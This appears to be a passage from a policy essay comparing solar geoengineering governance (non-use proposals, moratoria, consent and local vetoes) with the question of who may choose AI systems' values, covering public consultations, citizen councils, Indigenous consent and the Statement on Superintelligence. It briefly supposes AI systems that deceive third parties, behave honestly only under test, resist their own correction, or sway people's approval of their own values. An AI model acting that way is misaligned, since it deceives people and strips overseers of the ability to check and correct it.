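The state laws only partly match the non-use proposal. They cover rain-making as well as cooling, but they don't address patents or computer models. Biermann and colleagues want to protect poor countries from decisions made in rich ones, which was not a prominent concern for Florida's legislators.

| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Small outdoor experiments | When it could end |
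|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity decision, 2010 | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Allowed in a controlled setting | When the science is adequate and governments have considered the risks |
| Non-use proposal, 2022 | Funding, experiments, patents, deployment and promotion | Not allowed | Left open |
| Tennessee's law, 2024 | Releases meant to affect temperature, weather or sunlight | Not allowed | When the legislature repeals it |
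| EU Council's call, 2026 | Deployment | Left open | Not stated |

Supporters of non-use tend to count all of these as support for their position. *Who opposes solar geoengineering* (Bruggink, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), by scholars from the campaign, identifies eight common reasons for opposing the technology and finds that opponents increasingly use the language of "non-use". Even if they do, a government that wants a moratorium on deployment while research continues has rejected at least one of the five commitments.

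### Who may forbid it

Most of the proposal raises no problem of standing, because it concerns a government's own actions. Sweden can refuse to fund solar geoengineering, or keep experiments out of Kiruna, without anyone's permission. A country that signed the first four commitments would be doing much the same as the city of Alameda did, on a larger scale.

The difficulty is that the agreement is supposed to affect countries that do not sign it. Biermann and colleagues hope that a broad coalition would discourage research groups everywhere and, if it included the European Union and the African Union, bring voting majorities in international institutions within reach. Cutting funding would have an even stronger effect. According to UNEP's issues note, over 98% of funding goes to institutions in high-income countries. If those countries stopped paying, the research would largely end, including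 for people in poorer countries who wanted the results, so a few rich governments could effectively decide for everyone by changing their own budgets.

Governments also decide for everyone when they continue the research. Britain did not ask Bangladesh before funding ARIA's programme. So neither side can claim that its preferred policy doesn't limit other people's choices.

Biermann and colleagues write that vulnerable countries need "decisive control over whether and how to deploy", but they apply this standard to deployment and not to prohibition. Control over *whether* to deploy must include the power to approve deployment. If Bangladesh should have a veto over a programme, it should presumably have a comparable say over a prohibition, especially one that would be hard to reverse in time.

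By this standard, the African ministers' decisions are the proposal's best credential, because the ministers at least represent governments whose people would live under the result. The sixteen researchers who proposed it have no authority to forbid anything, and only three of them worked at institutions in the global South (in South Africa, Nigeria, and Trinidad and Tobago). The hundreds of academics who signed in support add expertise but no mandate, because they chose themselves.

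DSG, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, has complained about how the ministers reached their position. In *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, Hassan (2025) writes that civil society voices were "largely absent" from the ministerial process. She also thinks that the 2022 proposal, developed mainly in the global North, risks reinforcing the power imbalances it was meant to correct, and that its popularity with advocates gives a false impression of global agreement. DSG takes no position on the technology. Hassan would accept a non-use agreement if the countries most affected by climate change had shaped it from the start.

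Her complaint is fair, but it would be strange to hold African governments to a higher standard than the rich governments that decided to fund the research. Hassan acknowledges that DSG is itself based in the global North and depends on philanthropic money.

The complaint matters more because surveys have found relatively strong support for the technology in poorer countries. Without wider discussion, it is hard to tell whether a minister who calls for non-use is better informed than the public or simply disagrees with it.

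Researchers from poorer countries are also divided. In a 2025 post on the website of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, the Nigerian scholar Chukwumerije Okereke, one of Biermann's co-authors, and the Nigerian campaigner Nnimmo Bassey wrote that Africa is "not a solar geoengineering test site". Dhanasree Jayaram, who works in India, has urged the global South to rally against the technology. But Atiq Rahman of Bangladesh, Paulo Artaxo of Brazil and their colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2018 that developing countries must lead the research. All of them want poor countries to have more power, but they disagree about whether knowing more about the technology would give it to them.

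Governments are also split. In May 2026 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, set up a working group to assess the risks and develop rules, according to the newsletter *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*, which linked the move to India's persistent heatwaves. Studying the risks doesn't commit India to deployment, or even to outdoor research. But India, which has about as many people as all of Africa, is preparing rules for the technology and so has not yet decided to renounce it.

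### Three routes to an agreement

Supporters do not expect every country to sign a treaty at once. VanDeveer and colleagues describe three ways an agreement could begin without the great powers.

In the first, civil society would lead. Universities, science academies, funders and campaign groups would restrict solar geoengineering wherever they had influence, and governments would follow. The model is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which grew out of a campaign founded by six non-governmental organisations. The United States never joined, but its landmine policy became more restrictive over time.

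The second route would start with a regional treaty. Twelve African states negotiated the Bamako Convention, which prohibits imports of hazardous waste into Africa, because they thought the global treaty on waste was too weak. The convention now has 27 parties. An African non-use treaty could begin the same way, building on the ministers' decisions.

The third would be a club of like-minded states from several continents that would invite others to join. VanDeveer and colleagues compare this with the Schengen Agreement on open borders, which five European countries signed and which now covers at least 27 members. They also mention the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began with talks among eighteen countries.

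These examples show that agreements can start small, but some are poor models for a non-use agreement. Countries wanted to join Schengen because only members got open borders. A non-use agreement offers no such reward, since countries outside it would get the same unaltered atmosphere as members. A regional ban on waste works because governments can turn away the ships carrying it, but an African treaty could not keep out particles released over Texas. The nuclear treaty allowed five states to keep their weapons, which is nearly the opposite of what the campaign wants.

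The landmine treaty is a better precedent, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it because they feared Russia. A government facing catastrophic heat might likewise leave a non-use agreement just when the agreement was meant to restrain it.

A partial agreement would also mostly attract governments that already thought deployment was a mistake. The unilateralist's curse weakens when fewer actors are able to deploy, but because these governments were already opposed, their signatures might reduce the danger only slightly. The main benefit would come later, if a government more optimistic about deployment took office in one of those countries and inherited its predecessor's promise not to deploy.

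## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

A government that signs a non-use agreement gives up something nobody has used. Mathur reported in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (2026) that no programme large enough to cool the planet was under way in October 2026. But AI developers already choose the values of widely used systems. If everyone has a claim over the world's temperature, perhaps everyone has a similar claim over those values, but that depends on whether the two choices are alike in the ways that matter.

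### The argument from precedent

The reasoning would go like this:

1. Choosing how much to cool the planet has certain features, such as effects that nobody can escape.
2. Those features give people outside the deciding government or company some claim to be heard, to refuse or to decide.
3. An AI value choice has the same features.
4. People therefore have the same claims over an AI value choice.

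No court or treaty has settled who may decide on solar geoengineering, so the dispute does not set a precedent for AI in the sense of an earlier judgment that a court can follow. ARIA's *Who decides?* (November 2026) acknowledges that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology, or who would control it. The second premise therefore has to be defended on its own merits. At most, the reasons people gave about geoengineering can be applied to AI where they also apply. Sámi authority over Sápmi, for example, is not a feature the two cases share, so the argument cannot use it to support a claim over AI.

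The features also support different claims.

| Feature | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|
| Effects nobody can escape | A hearing for everyone affected |
| Few actors able to act | Limits on what those actors may do alone |
| Disagreement about what is good | Voting or bargaining, instead of leaving the choice to experts |
| Commitments that are hard to reverse | A right to refuse, or at least a moratorium |
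| Small steps that lead to large ones | A say well before deployment |

Researchers have debated at length what such comparisons are good for, mostly using nuclear technology as the example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz argues that many uses of the analogy do not need close similarity. This is a reply to the common objection that the technologies are too different, since software is hard to detect and private companies dominate AI.

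Nuclear history can supply concepts for thinking about AI. Some writers have adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter one another from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage AI infrastructure. The history can also show why proposals fail. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and rivals may reject AI rules for the same reason. The history can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving up control of atomic energy.

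Copying a policy directly, by contrast, does require the two cases to be closely alike. Another limit, acknowledged in the works Hatz reviewed, is that history happened only once, so nobody can check what would have followed from another choice. Hatz adds that AI changes so quickly that the most relevant comparison may shift before researchers finish studying it.

These limits weaken forecasts more than they weaken moral claims. The forecast that protesters could stop an AI company because protesters stopped SCoPEx rests on very few cases. The argument that a person whose life an AI would change deserves a hearing, just as a farmer whose rainfall would change deserves one, does not depend on how SCoPEx ended. But it does require that the farmer deserve a hearing because the decision would change her life, since that is the feature the two cases share. This is a stricter test than a comparison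 has to pass when it is used only as a source of ideas.

Few people have compared solar geoengineering and AI directly, and some who have were looking for lessons about geoengineering. *When Governance Lags* (Peterson and Nicholson, 2026) draws lessons for solar geoengineering from AI, gene editing and carbon removal, with the aim of "orientation rather than prediction". It includes AI partly to show how governance struggles when several disruptive technologies develop at once.

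### Whether people can escape an AI's values

A person who switches to another chatbot can still be affected by the AI systems that other people use. A job applicant, for instance, does not choose the software an employer uses to read her application. She can apply elsewhere, but that does not help if most employers use the same software. A change in the climate is physically impossible to escape, but whether a person can escape an AI system depends on how widely people use it and how much power they give it.

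*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly for treating AI as a global commons, partly because of its externalities, meaning its effects on people who took no part in a transaction. Externalities give outsiders a claim, but they can be small or local. A farmer in Kenya has almost no claim over the values of a writing assistant used in Norway, but a very strong one over the values of an AI as powerful as Yudkowsky imagined.

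A developer can also give different versions of a system to different users or countries. In the earlier example of five countries that wanted between 0 and 1.5°C of cooling, even the best single level left a total loss of 2.1. If each country could have its own temperature, the loss would be zero and nobody would need to vote. Developers can set many AI values separately in this way. A meal-planning system can follow one family's religious rules without applying them to another family, so its developer has little excuse for imposing one answer on both. This flexibility is probably the best reason not to apply the rules proposed for geoengineering to every AI value choice.

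Separate settings work less well for values that govern how an AI treats people other than its user. If a salesman's AI is willing to mislead customers, it can still deceive a customer who has chosen an honest AI for herself. Letting each country choose has a similar problem. A government could pick a version that reports dissidents to the police, and the dissidents would be no more able to escape it than they would a single global model.

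Somebody would also have to decide which values users may change, which again raises the question of who has the authority to decide. The claim that people worldwide should have a say therefore applies mainly to the core values that determine what an AI may do to people who did not choose it and how far anyone may alter the AI.

### One temperature and many values

People disagree about what is good in both cases, but not in quite the same way. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, calls it the most plausible path to catastrophic climate change, though its author once hoped the idea might ease the polarised argument over climate policy. Keith is far more optimistic about modest cooling. Much of that disagreement is about facts, so better evidence might narrow it. Evidence is less likely to settle whether an AI should put honesty before kindness.

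Even if a company and an elected parliament agreed on a rule for AI, though, they might not have the same right to impose it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that Google and the European Union both want AI not to reinforce biases, but argues that it may still matter a great deal for democratic legitimacy which of them makes the rule, and on what authority.

Having several values to rank causes a separate problem for voting. Cooling can be measured on one scale, and a country that wants 0.5°C will normally prefer 0.8°C to 1.5°C. When preferences follow this pattern, one level can beat every other in a majority vote. Values have no such scale. Suppose three equally large groups are deciding what an AI should put first when truth, preventing harm and obeying the user conflict.

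| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Truth | Preventing harm | Obedience |
| B | Preventing harm | Obedience | Truth |
| C | Obedience | Truth | Preventing harm |

Two of the three groups prefer truth to preventing harm, two prefer preventing harm to obedience, and two prefer obedience to truth. Whichever value wins, a majority prefers another. If the groups vote on two options first and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of voting therefore chooses the AI's values, even though every vote is fair.

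The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century, and it arises only for some sets of preferences. It could also arise in solar geoengineering, because governments would also have to choose where to inject the particles, and a plan that suits one region's temperature might not suit its rainfall. But Weitzman's voting rule depends on everyone choosing a point on one scale, and it has no obvious equivalent for AI.

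An AI's values are also harder to check than the world's temperature, which thermometers can measure even if scientists then argue about the cause. An AI can appear honest in every test its developer thought of and still behave differently elsewhere.

The most important difference is that an AI's values can influence how people judge those values, whereas particles in the stratosphere can't persuade anyone that a cooling programme succeeded. If millions of people ask an AI about politics and morality for twenty years, the AI might be part of the reason they later approve of its values. Approval after the fact is therefore weaker evidence for an AI than for a cooling programme, which strengthens the case for giving people a say early. The AI's influence is also a problem for idealization procedures, because an AI that works out what better-informed people would want has considerable influence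 over what counts as better informed.

### Who can act, and who can stop them

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of solar geoengineering by Jeffrey Heninger, lists several similarities with AI. In both cases, a single actor could affect the whole world, and governance is unclear or missing. Heninger also expected artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities) to be expensive enough to limit the number of actors, but not so expensive that only the largest countries could afford it. But computers are getting cheaper faster than aircraft are, so the number of capable actors could grow more quickly for AI.

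The number of actors does not by itself create a claim, but it matters because people who are unable to act cannot protect themselves by building an alternative. This applies to the most advanced AI, which very few companies can afford to develop.

It is less true after a model's release. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that models spread cheaply once a developer releases the weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the ability to develop AI spreads quickly to smaller actors that governments will find hard to monitor. Someone who has the weights can retrain a model to serve different values. So a few companies can build the strongest systems, but many more people can change the values of somewhat weaker ones, and the unilateralist's curse applies again.

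An agreement among the largest developers would therefore leave out many of the values in use, and governments would find it hard to agree on common rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of treaties and concludes that central rules for a new technology are hard to agree when a few states have much more at stake, or when companies know much more than governments. Both conditions apply to AI. The first applies less to solar geoengineering, because no country yet has a lead to protect.

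Geoengineering experiments also need a physical site. SCoPEx needed a launch site and the Alameda study needed a waterfront, so in each case someone there could refuse. AI training needs a data centre, and a town may be able to refuse to host one. But that would block only the building. The company could train the same model elsewhere, and most of the people affected by the model's values would never hear about the town's decision.

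Outsiders may not be able to tell when an AI is being trained. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that a nuclear power station under construction soon becomes recognisable, while a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. Solar geoengineering is easier to observe, and Mathur reports that the EU is offering €35 million for work on detecting it and tracing its source.

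Several works in Hatz's review propose controlling the advanced chips that AI training needs, because chips are physical objects and relatively few companies supply them. This would give chipmakers, or the governments of countries that host them, the power to refuse, but a person in Lagos would have no more say than before.

### Reversing a choice already in use

*A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a book chapter on stratospheric aerosol injection and catastrophic risk, concludes that governance "would have to be near perfect for multiple decades" to avoid the worst dangers. Mistakes in most choices about AI values are easier to correct. If a company finds that it has made its chatbot too deferential, it can retrain or withdraw the model without causing anything like termination shock.

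Some AI choices are much harder to undo. A company cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* includes "autonomous agents acting without alignment" among AI's "one-way doors". A system able to prevent its own correction would be less reversible than any cooling programme, because sulfate particles fall out of the stratosphere on their own. The argument for a right to refuse is therefore strong for such a system and fairly weak for an ordinary chatbot update, although it may be hard to tell the two apart in advance.

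The institutions that choose values can also become hard to replace. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed global body could be worse than many overlapping ones. Advocates of a worldwide authority over AI values should worry about this, because the authority's mistakes would be as hard to escape as a company's.

Solar geoengineering has a wide gap between experiment and deployment that AI lacks. A year of 1°C cooling would take almost five billion times as much material as SCoPEx's largest planned release. Somebody would first have to build a fleet of aircraft, so opponents would have years to notice and object. With AI, a company can release a model to the public partly to find out how it behaves, and AI Impacts notes that the line between testing and deployment is ambiguous. Lock-in is therefore a more serious worry for AI, because there may be no obvious moment before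 deployment to hold a review.

The two cases also differ in what happens if the world cannot agree. Without agreement on solar geoengineering, the sky stays as it is, whereas without agreement on an AI's values, existing systems keep the values their developers gave them. A rule that nobody may change those values without everyone's consent would therefore protect the developers' choices, much as a veto over reductions in geoengineering would protect a free driver who had already cooled the planet. A developer cannot avoid choosing values by building a "neutral" system that does whatever its user asks, because obedience is also a value.

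### How the incentives compare

Worldwide funding for solar geoengineering research from 2007 to 2025 came to about $340 million, half of it public, according to POST. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026 alone, according to Fitzgerald's end-of-October count in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). At that rate, the four companies spend $340 million about every four hours.

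This comparison is not quite fair, because it sets a research budget against spending on chips and buildings, some of which have nothing to do with AI. The cost of deployment is a better comparison. AI Impacts estimates that stratospheric aerosol injection would directly cost $1–10 billion a year, and the four companies spend $10 billion in about five days. So a lack of money in the world cannot explain why nobody has deployed solar geoengineering. One difference is that a company can charge for what its data centre produces but has no way to charge people for cooling the planet.

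Most of the hoped-for returns on AI have not yet arrived. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (the cash left after operating costs and investment) fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Four tech giants lost almost $900 billion in market value after the latest results. Investors can evidently put pressure on AI developers, but they care about profit, and an AI with values that most people reject might be very profitable.

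This spending no more gives the companies the right to decide on AI's values than owning aircraft would give a government the right to set the world's temperature. But it makes other people's claims harder to enforce. Harvard could suspend SCoPEx for a year of consultation at little cost. A company that suspended its main AI system for a year would still have to pay for expensive data centres, and its competitors might not pause.

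### Whether anyone resisted solar geoengineering

Heninger's case study belongs to a project on "resisted technological temptations", which covers cases where somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. If solar geoengineering is such a case, it offers some hope that people can also restrain AI.

Heninger traces the restraint to climate scientists, most of whom oppose the technology. As a result, IPCC reports do not recommend experiments and governments rarely fund them. When somebody proposes an experiment anyway, campaigners organise against it. Large countries are then unwilling to deploy something nobody has tested outdoors. He doubts that two more familiar explanations, fear of moral hazard and the absence of global rules, are enough. Fear of moral hazard would explain the restraint only if governments otherwise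 had sensible emissions policies, and the absence of global rules does not usually stop large countries from pursuing their interests.

The temptation to deploy solar geoengineering may have been smaller than it looks, so the fact that nobody has done so may not show much restraint. The case study puts the worldwide benefits at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, but the net gain to a large country at only around $10 billion a year. The AI Impacts essay says that nobody knows who could capture the value, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. It also describes the lack of deployment as unsurprising, because solar geoengineering works within months or years and the costs of warming are not yet very high.

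The resistance to research is better established. Experiments are cheap, scientists wanted to do them, and opponents helped to stop several. It is less clear that a lack of research holds governments back. Keith argues that the field needs "trusted assessment" of existing science much more than new science, according to *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel*. Dakota Gruener, who runs the research organisation Reflective and sat on the same panel, is less confident about what scientists know. Earlier that month, she wrote in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) that after six decades nobody could say whether the world could ever use stratospheric aerosol injection responsibly, and proposed 45 research activities to find out.

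Even if Gruener is right, filling the gaps might not lead to deployment. Britain pays for outdoor experiments but opposes deploying the technology. Heninger's explanation would be easier to believe if some government had said it would go ahead once the experiments succeeded.

The restraint may also be ending, and in a few years the technology may be better described as delayed than resisted. Commercial and philanthropic sources supplied over $60 million in 2025 (according to POST), more than a sixth of all research funding since 2007. ARIA plans to support five small outdoor experiments. Peterson and Nicholson reported in *SRM Governance Horizons* (2025) that Stardust aims to make its system deployable by 2030.

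Earlier history suggests that this sort of restraint can be fragile. Before 2006, an informal taboo kept the number of scientific papers on geoengineering to one or two a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work for AI, because the field already has a large literature and many people have built careers in it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. Such restraint is therefore more promising for AI systems that nobody has built yet than for the values of systems already on sale.

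Small failures of restraint also do unusually little harm in solar geoengineering. Make Sunsets ignored the norm against outdoor releases, and the climate did not measurably change, because the effect depends on how much material people release. The risk from nuclear power also grows with scale, since two plants carry roughly twice the risk of one. By contrast, the AI Impacts essay warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a norm that nearly every developer respected would not be enough.

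## Applying participation, consent and non-use to AI values

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant with a billion users. A dying woman's family asks the assistant to keep her diagnosis from her, and later she asks it what is wrong. Families and cultures disagree about what she should be told, and the company doesn't want its own staff to decide. It announces that the next version will use an idealization procedure to work out what better-informed people would want in such cases. The company also wants to make the procedure permanent, so that no later executive or government can alter it to suit themselves.

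Locking the procedure to prevent tampering is reasonable, but it also makes the company's own choices permanent. One of these is what "better informed" means. Most of the idealized people may want the assistant to tell the woman if it means knowing the research on how patients cope with bad news, but they may not if it means having grown up in a family that shields its dying relatives. The company must also choose how much agreement is enough. If 60% of the idealized people would tell her but the company requires two thirds, the procedure gives no answer.

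### Consulting a thousand people

Under the Oxford Principles, an AI company would have to publish its procedure for choosing values, consult the people it affects, and ideally get their consent. AI companies have tried something like this at least twice.

*Alignment Assemblies*, by the research organisation the Collective Intelligence Project, objects that decisions about AI fall by default to a small percentage of the people they are likely to affect. In 2023 the Project and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The team turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language, and trained a model to follow it. Anthropic thought this might be one of the first times that members of the public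 had collectively directed a language model's behaviour.

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a model trained on principles written by the public was less biased on nine social dimensions than one trained on principles written by its developer, Anthropic, and performed its tasks equally well. This is good evidence that the public can write workable rules. But Anthropic's staff might have reduced bias just as much by writing better principles themselves, so the result has little bearing on whether the public was entitled to a say.

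The Collective Intelligence Project took no money from the developers it worked with and kept editorial control of the consultations, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley*. This partly answers the worry that a company will ask only convenient questions, but it doesn't affect what the company does with the answers. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* objects that the public's constitution informed only parts of the model's training.

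In 2025, OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, ran a more international exercise on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected and explained the rankings, but did not review the Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material and criticism of pseudoscience.

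The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random rankings would have matched about half the time. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data before it applied the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced the model's judgements, so some of the agreement may come from that training.

OpenAI then used the disagreements to propose changes. Sometimes a researcher read people's answers and drafted a new rule, and sometimes an AI model did. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that people cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. This resembles the idealization procedure in a limited way, because somebody uses what people said about particular cases to infer a general rule they would accept. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether it had inferred correctly,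 and it listed this among the study's limitations.

OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. The company also expected to accept fewer changes to the rules highest in its hierarchy. Some caution is sensible there, because those rules guard against the worst misuse. But an idealization procedure would be at or near the top of any such hierarchy, where the public would have the least influence.

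Both companies notified the public by publishing their results and consulted a small sample, but neither sought the consent of the people their models affect. Nobody had authorised the participants to consent on anyone else's behalf, even though a well-chosen thousand people are enough to estimate what a population thinks. OpenAI kept the final decision for itself, despite writing that no "single person or institution" should define ideal behaviour for everyone.

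### Panels that would choose

Most new developments in 2026 are proposals to take some of that decision away from the companies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes public feedback as something the company is investing in. According to Lawfare, frontier developers use opaque internal processes to design their systems around the preferences and expertise of "a handful of employees".

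*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three AI constitutions from a pool of submissions by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts for its models would have to train them on one of the three. After two years, a new council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

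This goes well beyond consultation because the council would have the authority to decide, though only about what the US government buys. Companies could ignore the council and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same models.

The council would also be a kind of idealization procedure that uses living people, since it informs ordinary citizens and gives them time to reflect. Somebody still has to decide what "informed" means, and in Frazier's plan experts from government and industry would compile the briefing. But a council member who thinks the briefing is slanted can tell a journalist. A simulated person inside the company's assistant could complain only if the company had designed the simulation to allow it, and even then nobody might hear the complaint.

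Foreigners would have no vote on Frazier's council, although its decisions would affect them. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests a global consultation instead. Ideally, people would deliberate in person in as many countries as possible before a global citizens' assembly. Because there may not be time for that, the essay proposes starting online, through the AI platforms. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026.

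Speed is an advantage, but if the company in the example used its own assistant to ask people about its procedure, the assistant could influence the answers. Many people would also never see the question. About 2.2 billion people have no internet connection, an official of the International Telecommunication Union told a United Nations panel in July 2026. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, is designing community assemblies, which would be slower but could reach some of those people.

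### Consent over land, data and language

The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, held the UN panel on Indigenous Peoples and AI in Geneva. According to the unofficial transcript, Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said that the concentration of power in a few companies raised the question of "whose values and priorities are embedded" in AI systems. She wanted free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) to apply throughout the life of those systems.

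Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian at McGill University, asked the panel, "Do we or anyone else on the planet have a right to refusal?" She was talking about protecting knowledge, lands and waters, and did not answer the question.

In its statement to the same session, *Panel Discussion on rights of Indigenous Peoples and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus complained that developers were already scraping Indigenous languages, oral histories, faces and knowledge without consent. It said that clicking a box to accept terms online was no substitute, because the knowledge and the right to decide on its use are both collective. The caucus called on states, the UN and companies to obtain FPIC "in the development and application of artificial intelligence".

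Read literally, that could require any AI developer in the world to obtain the consent of Indigenous peoples across Asia. But the statement seems to mean something narrower, since most of its other complaints are about data, languages and exclusion from the design of systems.

Land is the most familiar case. Storslett said that data centres and related mining were already putting pressure on Sápmi. Kate Finn, an Osage citizen who runs the Tallgrass Institute, told Mongabay that Indigenous peoples consistently ask companies to respect their consent before building data centres on their land. The argument is the same as for a balloon launch, but a data centre uses far more land, water and electricity. As with other local vetoes, if a community refused, the company could still train the assistant elsewhere.

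People who consent to the use of their data can set licence terms that restrict what an AI does long after its training has finished. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has built an AI tool for recordings in the Māori language. The panel heard that the community controls the licence for the data, which prohibits using them for surveillance or discrimination.

None of this means that Indigenous peoples reject AI in general. Storslett wanted Norway's new language models to reflect Sámi life, and the head of the Sámi AI Lab told Mongabay that his researchers had the skill but lacked money. *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI*, from the UN's economic and social department, notes that the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues had already called in 2025 for Indigenous peoples to be meaningfully included in developing and governing AI. People who want to take part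 in making a system have a different complaint from people who want nobody to make it.

### Whether consent over data reaches an AI's values

Someone might argue from data to values like this:

1. Developers need a people's consent before they use its language and knowledge.
2. The assistant learned from that language and knowledge.
3. The company therefore needs the people's consent to the values the assistant serves.

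The conclusion doesn't follow. A quarry owner can refuse to sell stone for a courthouse without gaining a right to choose the laws its judges apply. Arista would probably dislike the comparison, because she told the panel that for most Indigenous people knowledge is not property that anyone can sell. If obligations continue after people share their knowledge, they have a stronger claim over what the assistant does with it than the quarry owner has over the courthouse. That supports conditions like Te Hiku Media's, but it doesn't give them a claim over the answer to a dying woman who has no connection with that knowledge.

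The claim is also hard to use as leverage. A company that dislikes a licence can leave the recordings out of its training data. If the language is a tiny part of that data, the company loses little, while speakers get an assistant that understands them badly and may still affect their lives.

An idealization procedure makes this worse, because it has to predict what particular people would want. The Asia caucus warned that existing information about Indigenous peoples is often incomplete, biased or rooted in colonial perspectives. The procedure will start from a poor description of a people unless they give the company the better information they wanted to protect.

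A deeper conflict is over who speaks for a people. Under FPIC, a people decides through its own institutions, whereas a procedure like the one Yudkowsky proposed predicts what individuals would want if, for example, they were better informed. Suppose a people's council refuses to take part, but the procedure predicts that its members would have agreed with better information. The company could then claim to know what the people want better than their council does. FPIC would give a people very little protection if an outsider could replace an actual refusal with a prediction of consent, particularly as colonial governments often justified overriding people by claiming to know what was good for them.

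A better argument for applying consent to AI values treats the assistant's core rules as a kind of law. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that a few private firms are effectively writing a new constitution for American life without input from citizens. If that is right, Indigenous peoples have a claim to good-faith consultation, as they already do over legislation that affects them. But everyone else subject to those rules also has a claim to be heard.

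A people can reasonably claim a power to refuse rules about how the assistant treats them in particular, such as what it does with their sacred knowledge or which body it treats as speaking for them. A developer can often set such rules separately, so a refusal would not decide anything for the rest of the world.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the statement had more than 50,000 signatories by November. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon.

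The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They said it should be "not lifted before" there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

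"Not lifted before" makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient, so governments could keep the prohibition even after both are met. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which means predicting how its builders will behave. A later declaration, reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, requires consensus only that it *can* be done safely. Scientists might agree that a careful team could build it safely and still expect a careless company to build it first.

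The prohibition could end, so it is a moratorium and not a permanent ban, but not all signatories describe it that way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban and denied that it was a temporary pause. People can sign the statement whether they expect its conditions to take decades to meet or never to be met.

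The campaign for geoengineering non-use rests mainly on an argument about fairness, since its founders doubt that any institution could control the technology justly. The Statement's conditions, by contrast, concern safety and public approval. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed one government would arguably be controllable, and that government might be popular enough to win public support for it. The Statement therefore doesn't settle whose values such a system should serve.

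The prohibition applies to the company's proposal if the new assistant would be superintelligent, however good the procedure is, but not if the assistant is an ordinary product. A superintelligence whose procedure nobody could ever change would have trouble meeting the condition about control.

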